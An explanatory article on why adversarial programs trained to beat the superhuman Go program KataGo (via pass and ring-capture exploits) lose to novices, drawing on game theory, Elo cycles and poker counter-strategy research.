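# Why opponents that defeat superhuman game programs often play badly overall

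## Beating one opponent and playing well

In computer game-playing, an adversary is a program whose training has a single purpose: to beat one particular opponent, the victim, using only legal moves. An adversary can defeat a victim that no human can match and still play badly against everyone else. The best-known case comes from the board game Go:

- An adversary beats KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, in more than 97% of games.
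- KataGo beats professional players.
- A beginner beats the adversary.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to beginners, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. People disagree about what the defeat shows about KataGo. It may come from a local error that has little bearing on KataGo's general skill, or KataGo may never have learned something its strength suggested it had. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of Go and of how KataGo works, and a few definitions from game theory.

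### The game of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Much of the skill is judging, long before any capture, whether a group will survive. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate holes that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it, even though its stones may stay on the board until the end. Mistakes about large groups are very serious because one capture can change the score by dozens of points.

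A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points it occupies or surrounds, and White adds a few points (komi) to compensate for moving second. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules that Wang and colleagues used mostly skip this step and score the board as it stands, so a program that passes too early can lose a game that two humans would have agreed it had won.

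Go ranks run from about 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. Wang and colleagues let the public play their adversary on the KGS Go server for a month. It played over 2,300 games and its rank settled at around 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the team, himself a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it planned its moves on the assumption that the opponent would reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped it much, since it also did poorly against other versions of KataGo.

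### How KataGo chooses a move

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from that position.

KataGo then searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, by walking down from the current position. At each step the walk goes to the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

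$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value estimate over everything the search has examined beyond *c*, *P(c)* is the policy output's probability for *c*, *N(c)* is the number of earlier walks through *c*, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of walks through *c* and its alternatives together. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the policy output rates highly and the search has explored little. When a walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position and the search updates the averages along the path. After a set number of visits (positions examined), KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits. Without search, it plays directly from the policy output. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is as strong as a weak professional without search and stronger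 than any human above roughly 128 visits a move.

But the search uses the same network to evaluate every new position in the tree, so if the network evaluates a certain kind of position incorrectly, the averages will be wrong too. The search corrects the error only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game.

KataGo learned by self-play, starting from random moves and without human games. The current network plays against itself using search. Training then adjusts the policy output towards how the search divided its visits among moves, and the value output towards the actual winner. The improved network plays the next batch of games. Wu's main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games, while the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million. Random noise in the choice of moves helps the program try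 moves it would otherwise ignore, but nearly all the positions it trains on come from its own games. Self-play gives some protection, because a weakness that is easy to find will lose games for one of the two copies, and training will tend to remove it. The weaknesses that remain are more likely to be in positions that KataGo's own style of play seldom reaches.

### Two different aims

A strategy, or policy, is a complete rule for choosing a move in every position. Write *v*(π, σ) for the average result that a player with strategy π gets against an opponent with strategy σ. Go is a zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. An adversary's training fixes the victim's strategy σ and looks for

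$$\max_{\pi}\; v(\pi, \sigma).$$

A strategy that reaches this maximum is a best response to σ. Someone who wants to be safe against every possible opponent has a different problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; v(\pi, \sigma).$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the value of the game is the best expected payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. When both players use strategies that guarantee this value, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of a strategy is how far a best response to it can push the player's expected payoff below the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy therefore has an exploitability of zero.

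In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against one opponent can be a poor strategy overall. Suppose an opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a game on average, rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the best response is to always play paper. The value of the game is 0, so the opponent's exploitability is 0.1. But "always paper" loses every game to "always scissors", so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player it beats. The equilibrium strategy plays each throw a third of the time. Nobody can exploit it, but it earns only 0 on average against the 40/30/30 player.

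The example also has the same structure as the Go puzzle. "Always paper" beats the 40/30/30 player, the 40/30/30 player beats "always scissors" by 0.1 a game, and "always scissors" beats "always paper". The adversary corresponds to "always paper", KataGo to the 40/30/30 player, and the beginner to "always scissors". The first formula doesn't reward the adversary for doing well against the beginner, so there is no reason to expect it to.

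Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the best response has to be a lopsided strategy, an adversary in Go could win by playing well, since a perfect player would presumably beat KataGo nearly every time. It could also win with a trick, and training will produce whichever solution it reaches first. Perfect Go is far out of reach, and a trick may be much easier to find.

Exploitability is a blunt measure in a game like this. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line and a player who always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes. Wang and colleagues track how much computation their adversaries use as well as their win rate. They also want to see the loop itself before they call something an attack.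 If somebody found a less compute-intensive way to train a program that was simply better than KataGo at Go, that program would also beat KataGo, but we would learn nothing about a specific weakness.

### Why a rating cannot represent the loop

A set of players is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A cycle is a closed loop of defeats, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ordinary talk of "stronger" and "weaker" players assumes transitivity, and so does the Elo system, which gives each player a single number. If A has rating *r*<sub>A</sub> and B has *r*<sub>B</sub>, Elo predicts that A wins with probability

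$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}.$$

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the logarithm of A's odds against B is proportional to *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>. Around any loop of three players, the rating differences add up to zero: (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) + (*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>C</sub>) + (*r*<sub>C</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>) = 0. In a cycle, each player is the favourite against the next, so all three logarithms are positive and no ratings can fit. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates if and only if the logarithms add up to zero around every loop of three players. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts a coin flip for each pairing.

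With unequal margins, the ratings can be misleading. If the three players from the example play each other equally often and a tie counts as half a win, the best-fitting Elo ratings are about +115 for "always scissors", 0 for the 40/30/30 player and −115 for "always paper". These ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. For example, they imply that "always paper" scores 34% against the 40/30/30 player, when it actually scores 55%.

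Balduzzi and colleagues also found a cycle in real Go results. One version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program, used only a value network and won 70% of its games against a version that used only a policy network. The policy version won every game against the program Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three pairings. Cycles in Go were therefore documented before anyone attacked KataGo, although one influential theory, which pictures the space of strategies as a spinning top, predicts that they die out as players get stronger.

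A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding many copies of an opponent that a player beats will inflate the player's rating. An adversary that beats KataGo would rank first in a pool full of KataGo copies, but the same program was a 17-kyu novice among people on KGS.

The claim that KataGo outplays professionals rests partly on a chain of Elo comparisons. Wang and colleagues start from ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30, and use matches between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. At 512 visits a move, they put it at about 4,500, against 3,845 for the best human. They acknowledge that the calculation assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C, and their own paper shows that this can fail. But the margin is large, and a separate check on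 the Go server KGS put KataGo without any search among the hundred best players in Europe. The estimate seems safe for ordinary opponents, but it doesn't cover opponents trained only to beat KataGo.

### Two readings of the defeat

The adversary's poor play does not by itself show how serious the victim's mistake is, and there are two ways to interpret that mistake.

On the shallow-flaw reading, the mistake is local and fixable. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions and no computer can play it perfectly, so every program must go wrong somewhere. A training process aimed only at finding such mistakes will eventually find one. KataGo still plays the positions that arise in normal games as well as it did before, and it seems harsh to call it incompetent because of a trick that nobody used in years of public play.

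The competence-gap reading is based on the kind of mistake KataGo makes. Its most damaging errors involve ring-shaped groups, which are stones connected in a closed loop around other stones. KataGo fails to recognize when these groups are in danger. Liberties, live groups and dead groups are among the first things beginners learn, and once they understand these concepts, they can apply them to a group of any shape. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* likewise treats the defeats as a puzzle about how networks learn concepts. On this view, KataGo learned a substitute that agrees with the real rule in nearly all of its own games, so the difference didn't show up in its win rate.

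Four kinds of observation bear on the choice, and they need not all point the same way.

If training KataGo on the positions that beat it makes the problem disappear, that suggests the flaw was shallow. Checking this requires an adaptive attack, meaning one trained afresh against the repaired program, because the program may have learned only to handle the old adversary's habits. If the new attacker wins with a slightly different form of the same idea, the program did not learn the general rule. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project website, reports that a simple ban on premature passing ended one exploit, while another, based on ring-shaped groups, came back after retraining. A wholly new trick after each repair would be harder to interpret, since the cause could be many unrelated small flaws or one deep problem that shows up in several forms.

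A fault that arose by accident in one training run should not appear in programs that other teams trained separately. If it does, the cause is probably something the programs have in common, such as self-play or the type of neural network. *Vision transformer*, another page of the project website, describes a Go program built on a different type of network to test whether the fault would go away. A shared fault need not be a deep one, however, because the same simple repair might work for all the programs.

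If KataGo finds the right move after a modest increase in visits, the network's initial evaluation is wrong but search can correct it. If it still picks the losing move after an enormous search, the misjudgement persists throughout the search tree. Win rates alone are a poor test of this because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a victim with more search may stumble into fewer of these positions. They compare it to someone who dislikes mushrooms and so seldom eats a poisonous one, whatever their skill at telling them apart. The cleaner test is to take fixed positions in which one move wins and another loses, and raise the number of visits on those.

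The case that KataGo's losses reveal a gap in its competence is strongest when someone can state, in terms a Go player would use, what the program gets wrong, and the statement correctly predicts failures in untried positions. By contrast, researchers can often make image classifiers fail with tiny changes to an image, and there may be no rule to state beyond the particular pixels. If KataGo's failures likewise depended on an exact arrangement of stones and vanished when an irrelevant stone moved, a shallow flaw would be a more plausible explanation. Human players provide a rough check, since a person can learn a plan from game records and carry it out with different stones elsewhere on the board, but could hardly memorise an attack that worked only for one exact pattern.

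## Attackers trained against a fixed Go program

Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo had hidden weaknesses by training new programs to beat it, without any hints about where the weaknesses might be. Their method, victim-play, takes its basic idea from an earlier attack on simulated robots and most of its techniques from AlphaZero. It produced two adversaries. The pass-adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, and many Go players dismissed it as a trick with the scoring rules. The cyclic-adversary, which is much harder to dismiss, wins by capturing ring-shaped groups. Both adversaries play Go badly, and the details of victim-play partly explain why.

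### How victim-play works

The victim is a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network does not change when it loses. This is realistic because developers often release a trained program and leave it unchanged, and anyone can download KataGo and run a private copy. The adversary can feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it has no access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass.

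In self-play, one network makes the moves for both sides and learns from all of them, while in victim-play the adversary's network learns only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. Wang and colleagues excluded KataGo's turns because learning from them would push the adversary towards imitating KataGo instead of exploiting it. The rest of the training follows the method used to train KataGo.

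The adversary also needs a different kind of search. A program in self-play can use its own network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary can't do this because its opponent is KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore changed how the search picks KataGo's moves. On the adversary's turns in the tree, the search uses the usual formula, which balances average value against exploration. On KataGo's turns, it runs the position through KataGo's network and samples a reply from the probabilities in the policy output.

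A trap shows what this changes. Suppose the adversary is considering a move, and let *V(b)* be its chance of winning if KataGo gives reply *b*. Let *q(b)* be the probability that KataGo's policy output gives to that reply. With many visits and accurate evaluations, ordinary search values the move at about

$$\min_b V(b),$$

because it expects the best reply. The adversary's search values the same move at about

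$$\sum_b q(b)\,V(b),$$

because it expects KataGo's typical reply. Say that one reply escapes the trap and wins for KataGo, while every other reply loses. Ordinary search values the trap at 0. If KataGo's policy output gives the escaping reply a probability of only 5%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.95 and plays it. A move that a careful beginner would refute can be the best move on the board against this one opponent.

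Drawing replies from the policy output predicts KataGo exactly only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs a full KataGo search every time it is KataGo's turn in the tree. This improves the predictions but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They trained both adversaries with the policy-output version and used the recursive one only for tests.

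The adversary's network starts with random weights. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, so it couldn't start from a copy of them, and Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage it to explore for weaknesses instead of simply becoming a stronger Go player. But a random network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, and a long list of losses contains little information about which moves were better. The adversary can still learn from lost games because its network, like KataGo's, has extra outputs that predict, for example, which player will own each point at the end.

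The other remedy is a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of its training. The adversary starts against an old checkpoint and moves to a newer one when its win rate passes a threshold, which was 50% in the early stages. After it reaches the newest checkpoint, the curriculum makes that network harder to beat by giving it more visits. The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages, starting with checkpoint 39, a tiny network from very early in KataGo's training, and ending with the newest network using 131,072 visits a move.

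The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers and KataGo's newest has 40, so one evaluation by the adversary takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. Both methods predict the opponent's replies with the opponent's own policy and raise the opponent's search budget in steps. Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search and in 65% when it searched 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated it in three ways, and the results ranged from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly better than the best human. KataGo at high visit counts is far stronger than that, so its defeats are harder to attribute to a weak victim.

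### The pass-adversary

Training the pass-adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 graphics processor). KataGo's newest network took at least 15,881 GPU-days to train, so the adversary used at most 0.13% as much computation. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) when the network played without search.

*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes how the adversary wins. The adversary takes a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, where the adversary leaves some weak stones. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

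The result then depends on the scoring rules. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches that player's stones and no others. The adversary's corner touches only the adversary's stones, so it counts. The large empty areas that KataGo surrounded also touch the adversary's scattered stones, so they count for neither player. Before counting, the rules remove only dead stones that couldn't survive even if their owner made every move from then on. The scattered stones could survive in that case, so they stay on the board.

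Wang and colleagues checked 250 of these games and found that KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, KataGo's value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning for the adversary, close to its true win rate of 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network had not learned to do so because KataGo's own games are so different from these.

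The attack no longer worked when KataGo searched only 32 visits a move. At 8 visits, the pass-adversary's win rate fell to 15% without the recursive search and 88% with it. At 16 visits, it won only 8% of games even with the recursive search.

#### The objection about scoring

Some Go players were unimpressed, and most of their arguments appear in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. KataGo wins these positions under any rules that people use to score their games, because two human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead. One contributor argued that KataGo was behaving as its users want, since its developers built it to play with people. Another thought there was nothing to fix, because a modest search removes the error, hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search, and training the network to recognize these positions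 without search would use up capacity it needs for positions that actually occur.

A co-author of the paper replied in the same discussion that the games used rules on which KataGo had trained. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network takes the current rules as input. The experiment used the most common set, which David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting close variants whose small differences don't matter here. KataGo has an optional setting that makes it pass earlier to suit human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had turned it off. A critic answered that KataGo's training could in principle have taught it about these positions, but that they may have been too rare for it to learn from. That is close to Wang and colleagues' own explanation, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether to call it a fault.

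Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, add that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play, so the error is harmless under human rules largely by luck. They also suggest that the error may have lasted for years because it didn't affect human games. If people had been able to win this way, somebody would probably have noticed.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the pass-adversary as evidence about KataGo's general grasp of Go, since KataGo was far ahead by any human standard. But KataGo still made a mistake, because its network had the scoring rules as an input and was wrong about the final score by more than 200 points.

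#### Banning early passes

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to prevent these losses, allowing it to pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory its opponent could never take. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which confirms that early passing had caused the defeats. The patch did little harm to KataGo's ordinary play. Against the unpatched version, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both sides used 2,048 visits.

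Wang and colleagues ran the attack again on the patched KataGo with a longer curriculum, and got the cyclic-adversary. If the scoring trick had been the only weakness within reach, this second round of training should have failed or produced a program that was good at Go.

### The cyclic-adversary

The cyclic adversary captures a large group of KataGo's stones. The capture would count under any rules, so the attack doesn't depend on how the game ends.

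*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, goes through one game in detail, with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team who plays at 6 dan. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and an earlier version of the cyclic-adversary played White with 600.

The adversary's first moves are odd and weak. By move 9, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human in KataGo's position would have a large advantage.

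At move 20, the adversary begins its lure by building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players normally regard as dead. Elsewhere it plays close to the edges, so KataGo comes to dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

The adversary starts its encirclement at move 74, when KataGo's stones have begun to close in on the small group. Over more than 100 moves, it gradually surrounds those stones, using the small group as bait. The surrounding stones end up connected in a loop around the bait and cut off from KataGo's other stones.

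Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Simple moves would save the ring, and Pelrine thinks a person who has played for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after that nothing can save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, and KataGo loses by 83.5 points.

In a typical defeat, KataGo's value output gives it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game and drops only just before the capture, often with one move to go. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before the final drop. In one game, it was at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250, above 99% on move 254, below 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268 and below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

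Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, searching 600 visits a move, against both versions of KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
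| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The adversary does slightly better against the unpatched version, so its wins can't be due to a weakness introduced by the ban on passing. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 72% runs from roughly 58% to 84%. Even so, the adversary won most of its games against 10 million visits a move, a search that would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer.

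Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with a search of 128 to 600 visits, and searching more may have made it worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that its strategy gains little from looking further ahead. A player that won by reading the position better would normally improve with more search, as KataGo does.

Training the cyclic-adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 109 times as much computation as the pass-adversary used and about 14% of what KataGo's newest network used. The cyclic-adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but those games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so heavily in the later stages of training. Much of the computation went toward the last few points of win rate. An earlier version that had used 7.6% of KataGo's computation won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits, and one that had used 4.7% won 65%.

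Timbers and colleagues suggested measuring how hard an exploit is to learn, and this measure clearly separates the two weaknesses. The early pass took little training to find, and a small amount of search or a simple rule fixed it. The fault with rings took a large training run to find and persisted under very heavy search. Though this exploit was hard to find, people have since learned to use it without a computer.

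### How badly the adversaries play

The cyclic-adversary was a 17-kyu player on the KGS server, and it lost to Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors. Wang also beat the pass-adversary twice, by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a 361-point board, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

In all these games, including those on KGS, the adversary's search predicted that its human opponents would reply as KataGo does without search, so some of its blunders may have been reasonable moves against such an opponent. The games show that the adversary, including its search, is weak against people, but not how much of the weakness comes from its network's poor judgement and how much from the wrong predictions.

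The adversary's games against KataGo contain separate evidence that it has little general skill, and the predictions are much closer to the truth in those games. *Cyclic attack*, a page that collects sample games, lists ten at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The margins are probably wide because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the adversary either captures a large group or gives up almost everything in the attempt.

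The adversary's success also depends on board size. It trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, with about a tenth of its games on boards smaller than 12 by 12. In tests against KataGo at 8,192 visits, it won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. Those are also the boards on which it builds the ring, and it has no other way of beating KataGo.

Pelrine's team also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In each one, it had lured KataGo into forming a ring or something one stone short of a ring. In six of them, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play, but failed to. Wrong predictions of KataGo's replies explain some of these failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary may also misjudge rings itself, or may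 be too weak at Go to capture them reliably.

#### An older, weaker KataGo resists

A weak KataGo was also harder for the adversary to beat than a strong one. Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic-adversary at many points in its training against three versions of KataGo without search: the newest network, trained for 11.8 billion steps; checkpoint 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training; and checkpoint 39, trained for only about 45 million steps. The attack that beat the newest network also worked well against checkpoint 127 but did badly against checkpoint 39. Early in its training, the adversary had learned to beat checkpoint 39 but mostly lost to the two stronger networks.

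An expert on the team studied sample games from the whole training run. At first the adversary won by small, inconsistent tactics, and the expert found no plan that a person could describe. After about 220 million training steps it had a recognisable method: it gave up most of the board, led KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo ignored them until the huge group ran out of liberties. This worked against the newest network without search, but almost never when that network searched 4,096 visits. Attacks on rings took over from about 270 million steps. The adversary did not reliably set traps that closed several moves before the capture until near 500 million steps, and these traps beat KataGo with search.

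Checkpoint 39 became harder to beat when the method with the huge group appeared. According to the expert, this network makes many defensive moves when it is far ahead, including unnecessary ones, and some of them happen to capture the stones around the huge group and save it. Human beginners often play this way because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. Checkpoint 39 apparently didn't detect the trap, and it still lost some games. The expert based this explanation on sample games, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it, for instance by making a stronger network defend more often.

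Something similar happened to the pass-adversary. For much of its training, it won more than 90% of its games against both checkpoint 127 and the newest network. As it continued training against only the newest network, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%.

### Why the training doesn't teach good play

A random start alone doesn't explain why these adversaries play badly, because KataGo also started from random weights and became superhuman. Wang and colleagues ran one attack from an early KataGo checkpoint, number 63, so this adversary began with some knowledge of Go. It still learned a trick. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. The patched KataGo had to keep playing when it should have passed, and the adversary learned to set up these standoffs and wait. The adversary lost to the unpatched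 KataGo. In this run, a better start was not enough to steer the training away from tricks, but one run can't show that the starting point is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues don't report how this adversary did against people.

A more likely cause is the adversary's training games, which contain only positions that come up against KataGo. If KataGo never invades a certain kind of corner, the adversary never has to defend one, and its network isn't trained to evaluate such a corner correctly. A beginner who invades that corner puts the adversary in a position it has never trained on. For human opponents this is an inference, because nobody on the project checked which positions the adversary misplays against people. The two checkpoint results support it, especially the pass-adversary's falling win rate against checkpoint 127, which it could once beat but no longer could after it stopped playing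 that checkpoint in training.

The way training scores a game also means that many mistakes don't count against the adversary. KataGo takes advantage of the adversary's bad opening and has a large lead by move 9. But the adversary later captures a group worth more than that lead, so the game goes into the training data as a win, and the value output learns that the bad opening led to a win. A sound opening would have received the same label. When the adversary wins nearly every game with either kind of opening, the results do little to steer training toward the sound one. Against a person who defends the ring, the adversary never makes up its early losses, and they decide the game. This account fits Wang and colleagues' commentary on the games, but it is again an inference. A direct test would be to train an adversary on the final margin, or against several different opponents, and see whether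 its openings improve.

The third cause is that the search relies on predictions of KataGo's replies. In the earlier example, a trap had a value of 0.95 because KataGo finds the escape only 5% of the time. If a human opponent finds it 90% of the time, the trap's value against that opponent is 0.10, but the search will still value it at 0.95 and the adversary will play it. More visits can't correct this, because they only make the estimate of 0.95 more precise.

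This is the cause for which Wang and colleagues have direct experimental evidence, although only from games against KataGo. The faster search models KataGo as playing without search, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. Replacing it with the recursive search raised the pass-adversary's win rate at 8 visits from 15% to 88%. An older version of the cyclic-adversary won all its test games with the recursive search and did worse with a faster one. In 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had blundered from a winning position. When Wang and colleagues replayed the five decisive positions with the recursive search, simulating 10 visits for KataGo was enough to find the right move in two of them, and simulating 100,000 was enough in all five. Better predictions of the opponent can therefore turn losses into wins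 with no change to the adversary's network.

Nobody ran the matching experiment with people, in which the adversary would search using a good model of a human player. Wang and colleagues doubt this would help much because the adversary did poorly against other KataGo checkpoints. That argument holds only if the search used each checkpoint's own network to predict its replies, as they designed it to. If it did, checkpoint 39 resisted an adversary that predicted its replies correctly, so the weakness must lie at least partly in what the adversary's network learned. But human beginners differ from checkpoint 39 in many ways, so the 17-kyu rank could still understate what the same network would achieve with a suitable model of its opponents.

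## Counter-strategies in poker and in simulated robot contests

The Go adversaries may play badly for several reasons at once. They train only on games against KataGo, those games don't reward sound openings, and their search models KataGo's replies. Two other kinds of contest make these causes easier to separate. In poker, a computer can compute a near-exact best response to a fixed opponent without training a network, so quirks of training don't affect the result. In simulated robot contests, researchers can change what the victim perceives and check whether the adversary still wins.

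### Poker programs built to beat one opponent

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages. In each round of betting, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's chips, or raise by a fixed amount. Researchers measure results in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

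Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, built counter-strategies to seven poker programs. The full game has almost 10<sup>18</sup> states, too many for an exact calculation at the time, so they used an abstraction, a simplified game of about 6.5 billion states that treats similar hands as the same. They typically watched a target play five million hands against a simple program that never folds, and counted how often the target folded, called or raised in each situation. They used these frequencies as a model of the target and calculated the best response to it within the abstraction. They then played each counter-strategy in the full game against its own target, the other six targets and CFR5, a program close to a Nash equilibrium of the abstraction.

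The best response to PsOpti4, an early near-equilibrium program, won 137 millibets per hand from PsOpti4 but lost to all seven other opponents, by between 85 and 231. The best response to A60, a failed attempt at an exploitive program, won 2,170 from A60, nearly three times what A60 would have lost by folding every hand. It lost to every other opponent by between 305 and 701. The seven counter-strategies lost 42 of their 49 pairings with opponents other than their own targets.

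A60 is a poor player, and CFR5 beats it by 93 millibets per hand. Yet A60 beat all six counter-strategies aimed at other programs, much as a novice beats the Go adversary. Four of the players also form a cycle. The counter-strategy to A60 beats A60, which beats the counter-strategy to PsOpti4 by 227 millibets per hand. The counter-strategy to PsOpti4 beats PsOpti4, which beats the counter-strategy to A60 by 442.

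Rock-paper-scissors shows why a best response can be fragile. If the 40/30/30 player from the earlier example improves to 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the best response is still to always play paper. It earns only 0.01 a game instead of 0.1, but is just as exploitable as before. Similarly, a poker player near equilibrium bluffs at roughly the rate that makes calling and folding equally good for an opponent with a middling hand. If the player bluffs slightly less often, the best response is to fold such hands every time, and the next opponent can take the pot by bluffing more.

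Exact calculations in a much smaller game support this. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with so few cards that a computer can work through every possible hand. They compared counter-strategies designed to beat opponents that departed from equilibrium by different amounts. The most exploitable was the full best response to the opponent that departed least. That strategy could lose 3.01 chips a hand to a worst-case opponent, in a game where each player starts by putting one chip in the pot.

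Li and Huang's finding seems to clash with the Texas hold'em results, where the counter-strategies to the weakest targets did worst against the other programs, because the two studies used different measures. Li and Huang calculated the loss to an ideal opponent, while Johanson and colleagues measured results against seven existing programs, none of which was designed to punish the counter-strategy. A counter-strategy can do reasonably well against such programs and still lose disastrously to an ideal opponent.

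### Hedging with the restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues then looked for counter-strategies that give up some of the gain against the target in return for safety. Suppose a player has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. In the other 25%, the new version may do anything, including whatever would hurt the player most. The restricted Nash response is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* (0.75 in this example) and may play freely otherwise.

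The modified game in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) starts with a weighted coin toss that only the opponent sees. The toss leads either to a copy of the game where the opponent has to follow the model or to one where it can play as it likes. The player can't tell which copy it is in, so it needs one strategy that does well in both.

Let τ be the model and *e*(π) the exploitability of a strategy π. The free opponent will choose its best response to π, which holds π to the value of the game minus *e*(π). The value of the game is a constant, so the restricted Nash response is the strategy that solves

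$$\max_{\pi}\;\bigl[\,p\,v(\pi,\tau)-(1-p)\,e(\pi)\,\bigr].$$

The solution is an equilibrium strategy at *p* = 0, where only exploitability counts, and a best response to the model at *p* = 1, where only the gain against the model counts. At *p* = 0.9, one chip won from the model offsets nine chips of exploitability.

Johanson and colleagues prove that, for every *p* above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability can do better against the model, because such a strategy would score higher on the formula.

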